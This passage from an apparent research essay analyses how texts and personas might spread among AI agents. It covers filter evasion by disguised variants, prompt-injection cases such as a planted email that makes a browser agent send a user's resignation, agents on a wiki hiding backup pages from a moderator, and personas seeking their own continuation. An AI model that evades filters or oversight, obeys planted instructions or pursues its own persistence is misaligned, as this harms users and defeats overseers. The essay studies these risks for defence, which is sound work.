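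So the personas could still run, but running them took more effort, which may have mattered most for new users. Somebody devoted to a persona will set up an API account to keep it, but somebody who has just come across a seed on Reddit probably won't. An agent that already uses the API would not face this obstacle.

### Do obstacles breed resistance?

An obstacle may remove the texts it was designed for and leave more room for those that get past it. *Interactive Alignment* compares this to antibiotic resistance. An antibiotic can favour resistant bacteria even at concentrations too low to stop susceptible ones from growing. Chassang argues that weak safeguards similarly lead agents to learn ways around them, and that these techniques then spread through files, prompts and code.

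Suppose that an ordinary text has an *R* of 1.5 and a disguised version has an *R* of 1.1, because the disguise makes it less appealing. A filter catches only the ordinary version:

- If the filter cuts the ordinary text's *R* by 20%, to 1.2, the ordinary text still spreads faster.
- If the cut is 30%, to 1.05, both spread but the disguised version gains ground. This corresponds to the weak dose of antibiotic.
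- If the cut is 40%, to 0.9, the ordinary text dies out and the disguised version keeps spreading.

A weak filter can be worse than a strong one in the long run, because the many surviving copies of the ordinary text give a disguised version more chances to appear. A second obstacle that lowers the disguised version's *R* by 15%, to 0.94, would stop both versions. Combining obstacles that require different disguises should therefore work better than improving one filter. Chassang draws other lessons from medicine, including detecting misbehaving agents early and removing the files they leave behind. He also suggests keeping some capable models out of wide use, as doctors keep certain antibiotics in reserve, so that other agents cannot adapt to the models that monitor them.

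In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas predicted that if developers suppressed Spiral Personas, subtler ones with new symbols would appear, perhaps within months. Lopez had already found two personas that switched to base64, an encoding that most people can't read at sight, but they switched before the suppression, so their disguise wasn't a response to it. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing seeds and spores from before and after each of OpenAI's changes. Lopez's archive of spores could supply some of the earlier material.

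GPT-Red provides better evidence of adaptation, since it kept finding stronger and more varied attacks as the defending models became more robust. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's web browser, describes how an earlier attacker could try an injection on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before using it. Copies on a feed don't get this help. OpenAI expects human attackers to keep adapting too, and thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

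Agents can also evade an obstacle by reasoning about it. Those on the German wiki named their backup pages so that the moderator would reach them last. This happened in the field and didn't take generations of selection. The antibiotic analogy fits such evasion poorly, because bacteria don't work out how a drug is being administered. Chassang acknowledges this limit and suggests insurgents as a second comparison. Insurgents depend on the people around them not to report them, so he proposes training agents to recognise bad behaviour in other agents, keep the evidence and tell humans about it.

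The analogy also fails in a way that favours developers, because a company that updates a model can change all the agents that run on it, while a doctor can't make every patient immune overnight. Douglas lists developers' control and the replacement of models every few months among the reasons his predictions might fail. A text that depends on one model's quirks may lose all its hosts before a version that can survive the change appears.

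### Similar models, open weights and trusted agents

Nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on a single model, so differences between models did little to slow the ideas that spread among them. OpenAI has shown that an attack can transfer between very similar agents. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office, then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Neither case shows how similar agents across the internet are to one another.

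Nobody can update or recall every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. OpenAI's control of GPT-4o therefore doesn't show what a developer could do about a persona on downloaded weights. Lopez expected Spiral Personas to persist in open models. She found one user who seemed to have used only DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models, but described this as one of the only cases that did not involve ChatGPT. So far, the evidence shows that personas can survive in open models, but not that they spread well from them.

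The pressure to give useful agents more access is easier to document. OpenAI says the generality that makes its browser agent useful also exposes it to instructions in emails, shared documents, forums and any web page. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but it found a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Platforms also give more access to agents they trust. On Moltbook, an established account can post four times as often as a new one, and trusted agents skip the maths challenge. A text therefore gains exposure if it keeps the agent carrying it in good standing.

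OpenAI advises users to keep agents logged out of accounts where possible, check before an agent sends an email or buys something, and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." These precautions would reduce the spread of text between agents. But they take up time that users hoped to save, so users have a reason to skip the precautions as agents become more reliable.

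## Could a text come to act as if it sought its own spread?

If a company's agents have been passing a slogan to one another by email and the company blocks email between them, the slogan may disappear. It may instead survive at a lower level because some agents were also posting it on a forum. Or agents that had only emailed it may begin to post it or save it in shared files because email no longer works. In the last case, the means of spreading have changed in response to the block, and an observer might say that the slogan was trying to get out.

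Goal-directed propagation is spread in which the means change with circumstances in ways that keep the spread going. One can test for it by blocking a text's usual route and checking whether the text continues to spread by another route that suits the new conditions.

The result can be expressed as the share of the lost spread that the agents make up for. If *R* was 1.5 before the block, email might have contributed 1.2 and the forum 0.3. If the forum's contribution stays at 0.3 after the block, the agents have made up for none of the loss and the slogan dies out. If it rises to 1.1, they have made up for 0.8 of the lost 1.2, or two-thirds, and the slogan keeps spreading.

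A text could also pass the test for the wrong reasons. The Crustafarian recruiting post on Moltbook asked agents to carry its message to Discord, Slack and Twitter. An agent that moved to Discord after a ban on Moltbook would only be following that list, so experimenters should block every route that a text mentions and see whether agents find another. An agent whose owner has told it to send out a newsletter might also look for other channels when email fails, whatever the newsletter contains. Experimenters should therefore give a comparison group of agents the same text without the part meant to make them spread it.

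Two earlier events resemble this test. When Reddit moderators removed Spiral posts in 2025, users founded their own forums and the spread continued there, but the idea came from people. When OpenAI erased its agents' June message board, new agents soon set up others, but the erased texts apparently played no part in this.

### What "as if" commits us to

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. With the physical stance, one predicts from the thing's physical makeup, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. With the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. With the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation,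 and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett applies this last stance even to clams, thermostats, and apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come.

He also claims that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. One can use the stance without accepting this. A text acts as if it sought its own spread if people who assume it "wants" more copies will correctly predict what happens to it, including in conditions that nobody had in mind when writing it. The text doesn't have to understand or feel anything. But the predictions have to be made in advance, because any popular text can be described afterwards as having wanted to be popular.

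We don't need the intentional stance to predict that some readers will copy a chain letter, because it contains a threat and an instruction to copy it. If the postal service stopped running, we would expect fewer letters under the design stance, but under the intentional stance we would expect the letters to find another way to spread. If they didn't, taking the intentional stance would only have made our prediction worse.

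Dennett compares a person from Earth with a Martian who predicts human behaviour by physics alone. The person knows, without any physics, that somebody who has stopped at a shop for a bottle will get back into the car. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, he says that such patterns of behaviour persist through disturbances that might as well be random. For example, a driver who finds one road closed takes another. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he argues that Martians who relied on physics alone would miss something perfectly objective. If he is right, whether a text acts as if it sought its own spread is a question of fact, and one way to test it is to block the text's usual route and see whether it spreads by another.

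However, only a text's host can detect that email has stopped working, so we would be predicting the behaviour of the text and its hosts together. The apparent purpose could be attributed to selection among texts, to the hosts' planning, or to the persona that a text describes.

### Apparent purpose from selection alone

The argument from selection goes as follows:

1. Agents copy texts with some variation, and the copies inherit features that affect how often agents copy them.
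2. Over many generations, selection accumulates features that lead to more copies, including some that matter only under certain conditions.
3. A text with enough of these features would keep spreading under many different conditions, as viruses do.
4. So a text could come to act as if it sought its own spread without anybody intending it.

Lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, shows how far selection can go without planning. It can insert its DNA into its host's, and the host then copies both whenever it divides. Serious damage to the host's DNA threatens this way of spreading, but it also activates the virus's dormant genes, and the host fills with new viruses and bursts. Lambda passes the test, but only for a kind of trouble that its ancestors encountered repeatedly.

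The equivalent in a text might be a line such as "If you can't post this now, save it and post it later." If obstacles stop one attempt in 20, and the line makes all of those attempts succeed later, a text with the line leaves about 5% more copies per generation than one without it. Starting from one copy in 10,000, the text with the line would make up half of all copies after about 180 generations. That takes a month at one generation every four hours, or three and a half years at one a week.

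The main objection is that texts have had too few generations of accurate copying. The Spiral wave grew from April to August 2025, long enough for about 18 generations at one a week. The added line also has to survive at least 95% of the times the text is copied, or errors will remove it faster than selection spreads it. Items in Ghafouri and Ferrara's telephone games survived the early retellings at about that rate, so losses in retelling would cancel the line's advantage.

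The line also deals with only one kind of obstacle. If ten obstacles each required its own line, and the lines became common one after another, the process would take 1,800 generations, or 300 days even at one generation every four hours. Developers may have replaced the models by then. Agents could shorten the process by combining lines from different texts. *Persona Parasitology* mentions that texts can mix much more freely than parasites' genes, which might speed up adaptation but would also make lineages less coherent. The objection is therefore strong for texts that people carry or agents retell, and weaker for texts that agents copy word for word.

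### What parasites would lead us to expect

Douglas developed the argument from selection in *Persona Parasitology*. He regards the persona as only an expression of the replicator, so he concludes that a persona's intentions reveal little about how the underlying text spreads. A persona may sincerely want peaceful coexistence while the text behind it exhausts its users and leads them to recruit others. Douglas thinks selection could even favour personas that express distress, or actually feel it.

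How a parasite spreads affects how much it harms its host. A parasite that spreads through prolonged contact needs its host to keep functioning, while one that can survive outside the host can do more damage and still spread. Douglas therefore expects a persona that depends on a long private relationship to do its user fairly little harm. A persona that spreads by getting its user to post on Reddit can do more harm, and one that spreads through training data needs the user only until its manifesto is online. When AI systems pass a text directly to one another, selection no longer limits the harm to people, though Douglas is unsure whether more harm would follow.

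He made several predictions, the most specific for the following year or so. He expected personas to divide into strains suited to particular platforms, such as Reddit or Discord, or to particular audiences, such as readers drawn to mysticism. He also expected features that help personas spread, such as advocacy for AI rights, to become common to all of them, and decorative features, such as spirals, to change more easily. He would count it as evidence against strong selection if personas still looked much alike in late 2026, and as evidence against the comparison with parasites if the same personas spread by several routes at once.

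Late 2026 has arrived, but there may be too few cases to judge. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, the moderator of a Reddit forum about controlling AI had the impression that submissions of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Another commenter rechecked previously tracked cases in December and found about half still active. Douglas had said beforehand that strains would take longer to diverge if personas remained rare. That qualification is reasonable, but it makes his main prediction hard to refute.

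One commenter expected the opposite of his prediction about symbols. Where nobody suppresses the personas, as on models that people run at home, being easy to recognise might help them. Their followers might then settle on fixed symbols, as religions do. Selection could explain either outcome, so a prediction is useful only if someone specifies in advance whether recognition helps or hurts the personas.

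Another critic denied that anything Darwinian was happening. The critic saw the personas' behaviour as a by-product of training, because training shapes a model's weights directly and copying weights produces no errors for selection to work on. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, an article on how new kinds of evolving individual arise, Rainey similarly argues that current language models change over time without reproducing, because developers carry improvements from one version to the next. But Douglas's replicators are posts, prompts and memory files, which exist in many varying copies, so the absence of copying errors in the weights doesn't affect them.

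### When the host does the planning

A bacterium can't work out how to help a virus around an obstacle, but an agent can do this for a text. The argument from planning hosts needs no long evolution:

1. An agent that has taken on a task looks for other means when the first one fails.
2. A text can get an agent to take on the text's own spread as a task.
3. So the spread of such a text can be goal-directed from the first host onwards.

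*Optimisation* (Douglas, 2026) distinguishes two ways for something to be very good at achieving an outcome. Selection may have favoured behaviour that happens to achieve it, or predictions about what will work may guide the behaviour. Douglas adds that real cases are often a mixture. In the argument from selection, a text's apparent purpose comes entirely from the first process, but a host that plans also uses predictions to guide what it does.

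An agent that directs its changes to a text can get it past a filter in fewer attempts than agents that copy blindly. If perhaps one random change in 1,000 would get the text through, blind copying would take about 1,000 altered copies to succeed. An agent that roughly understands the filter might write drafts that each have a one in five chance, and ten such drafts would have an 89% chance of including one that works. The agent can use that draft immediately and tell others why it works, whereas blind copying relies on selection to spread the successful version, which takes time.

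Predictions drawn from parasites may not hold for texts rewritten by an agent that can plan. Parasites specialise because it is hard to spread well by every route at once. An agent can write a short version for a chat and a long one for a forum on the same day, so a single text need not divide into strains. The agent can also post less once its owner objects to the cost. Douglas himself lists agency among the ways the comparison might fail.

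A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* thought that many of its predictions were invalid because an AI can tailor a message to its expected reader without waiting for selection. Someone replied that the process resembles human culture, in which people developed ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked. On this view, a single AI's reasoning will probably also cover only a small part of what many trials can explore. The reply seems right about features whose effects appear only after many copies, such as those that keep readers repeating a text a month later. The commenter's argument is stronger when feedback is immediate, as when a filter accepts or rejects each draft.

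The weakness of this argument is that the goal of spreading the text belongs to the host, which may stop pursuing it. The owner can give the agent other work, or the text can drop out of the context window. Each new host must also adopt the goal, and a model trained to resist prompt injections may refuse. A host that plans can bring the text to more readers, but it can't ensure that they will plan to spread it too.

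Planning can even hinder the spread of the task that prompted it. An agent trying to convince others that memory is sacred will write whatever persuades them, which may be an essay with no request to pass it on. Readers then adopt the belief without taking on the task of spreading it. If each planner wins two believers and a share *g* of those believers also take on the task, each planner produces 2*g* new ones. Unless more than half of the believers become planners, the planning dies out, although the belief may continue to spread.

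A text can avoid some of these problems by serving a goal that agents already have. On the July message board, recruitment messages spread because they seemed to help with tasks that OpenAI had set. But their spread is even weaker evidence of a text that causes its own spread, because agents would have reason to drop the messages once they stopped being useful.

Selection and planning could also work together. If selection produced one line that agents readily take on and pass on as a task, it would not need to produce a separate line for every obstacle. If that line also gave a 5% advantage, the 1,800 generations in the earlier example would fall to 180. Commenters on *Optimisation* discuss the general case, in which selection produces something that makes its own predictions and has a different objective, and one of them mentions cancer, parasites and fraud.

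Rainey describes contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that arose from the animals' own cells but now evolve as separate lineages. Similarly, an owner might write an instruction to make an agent more useful, and the instruction might then spread to other agents for reasons unrelated to that purpose. Rainey also expects the boundary between evolution and design to remain blurred in AI systems that reproduce. It would be just as blurred for texts that agents deliberately rewrite and then keep or discard according to how well they spread.

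### The persona as the agent

The researcher who wrote up the experiment in which a persona helped to train its successor attributes the goal to the persona itself. The argument can be set out like this:

1. What a model does depends largely on the character that it is playing, and a character can have goals, values and a stable view of itself.
2. Some characters' goals include their own continuation.
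3. A character can continue on any model that plays it faithfully, and a capable one with the right tools could arrange this.
4. So some personas could seek their own spread in the same sense that any AI agent seeks anything.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) supports the claim about characters. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, people who talk to a chatbot are talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms.

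How an AI would try to continue existing depends on what it identifies with. If it identifies with the current conversation, it might try to keep the user talking. If it identifies with the model's weights, it might resist the model's retirement. If it identifies with the persona, it might try to get the persona into training data. These are predictions from the intentional stance, and they differ enough to test.

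The researcher argues that the personas of 2025 relied on users to paste seeds because GPT-4o could write mystical prose that moved some people but couldn't set up a complicated training run. A persona on a more capable model might have other options, and it wouldn't need to steal any weights. It could do its riskiest planning on an open-weight model, where the developers couldn't monitor it, and use a stronger commercial model for narrow technical work.

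One could test this view against Douglas's with a persona that people enjoy talking to but that asks them not to copy it. This persona should stay rare if a persona's own goals drive its spread, but it may become common if spread depends on how readers respond to the text. A persona that asks to be copied but bores everyone would be a useful comparison.

The most serious objection is that training explains the behaviour. A critic of *Persona Parasitology* suggested that a model trained to maximise engagement or upvotes could learn to produce vaguely spiritual talk for users who respond to it. Seeds and messages between AIs would then be incidental. The critic's main evidence was that new cases seemed to stop appearing at scale once GPT-4o was gone. Marks and colleagues' account is compatible with this objection, because later training determines which character appears.

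The successor experiment does little to answer this question. The researchers had already trained GPT-4o to favour the persona. The persona did not look for a successor unprompted, and nobody blocked one method to see whether it would try another.

Behaviour that comes from training can still reflect a goal, since people's desires have causes too. On Dennett's account, the better description is the one that predicts more. If the behaviour is only a habit of one model, it should stop when that model is withdrawn, whereas a persona with a goal of continuing should find its way to another model. In 2025 the wave faded, and the personas that did move needed users to move them. This favours the explanation from training, at least for GPT-4o, but it is weaker evidence about a persona on an agent that can open accounts and copy files without help.

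### A simulation in which rules compete

Selection on the text in agents' files is probably weak now. Owners mostly keep prompts that do the job they want, and an agent that spends time promoting its own instructions does that job less well. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* expects selection to become stronger if large numbers of agents become self-sustaining, because texts that help agents earn money, run copies of themselves and gain influence would then last longer.

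Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* simulates a world somewhat like this. A hundred farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, are run by agents that follow short lists of written rules. In each round, an agent chooses a seed to plant and meets a partner with the other crop. The two read each other's rules, and if both agree to trade, they make beer. Each then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms die in each round, and the survivors' chances of winning new farms depend on how much they invested. A new farm inherits the rules of the farm that won it.

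Chassang tried four sets of starting rules, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each. All four told agents to return at least half of their beer to humans, though one relaxed this for some partners:

- The altruists had no rule about trading partners.
- The enforcers refused to trade with anyone who didn't promise humans at least 40%.
- The norm enforcers also refused partners who weren't selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one".
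- The pragmatic norm enforcers had similar restrictions but relaxed them when sharing across the population fell below 40%. They also shared only 30% after trading with someone who had not promised to share.

| Starting rules | Share of beer that humans received | Units of beer that humans received | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
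| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Chassang calls the share of beer that went to humans the alignment share. The figures are totals for whole runs, so they don't show that the share declined steadily. It collapsed fastest among the altruists, and over the last 20 rounds it averaged about 6% across the first three designs. It also declined in the pragmatic design but stayed higher than in the other enforcing designs throughout. The designs ranked the same way with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Rejecting trades was supposed to protect sharing, but farms were still rejecting many trades after they had largely stopped sharing.

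The norm enforcers' last rule helps farms that carry the same rule by reserving trade for them. Biologists call a gene with this kind of effect a green-beard gene, after Dawkins's imaginary gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them kind to others who have them.

A simplified model with only norm enforcers and selfish farms shows the rule's weakness. If a share *u* of farms are selfish, a selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability *u* and invests all its beer. An enforcer finds one with probability 1 − *u* and gives away a share *s*. The two grow equally fast when

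*u* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)

When *s* is one half, *u* is one third. Enforcers can drive out a few selfish farms, but they decline once more than a third of farms are selfish. The pragmatic rules harm their hosts less in a population that has turned selfish, because they change with the conditions. But Chassang wrote that flexibility into the starting rules, so it did not evolve during the simulation.

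The simulation also rewards expansion by design. Farms can spread their rules only by investing beer, and beer given to humans can't be invested, so sharing always leaves a farm less to spread its rules with. The agent also reads, in its instructions for that decision, that investment can win it new farms. Real agents may face the opposite pressure, because owners have reason to copy the settings of agents that serve them well. The runs therefore show what may happen if helping people slows an agent's reproduction, but they don't test whether helping would slow it in practice.

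The way agents revise their rules makes the decline harder to interpret. After each round, every agent uses its latest results to rewrite its rules, keeping to a maximum of ten. Chassang designed this step to improve performance, and the instructions emphasise new observations, especially about which seeds yield most. Agents can therefore weaken or drop rules about humans even if selection has no effect.

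Before that revision, there is a 25% chance that one of the program's ten rule slots is rewritten from scratch, so a particular rule has a 2.5% chance of being overwritten in each round. If farms gave away half of their beer until they lost the sharing rule and nothing afterwards, this overwriting alone would bring the average over 100 rounds down to about 18%. The altruists averaged 13.9%, so random overwriting could account for most of their decline. The enforcing designs averaged above 18%, which suggests that refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the loss.

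Assigning the new farms at random would show how much of the decline remains without selection. In Chassang's runs, agents inherit their rules only as a set. Another version of the experiment could let single rules pass between unrelated farms. A rule could then spread even while it made the agents carrying it less successful, as a parasite can.
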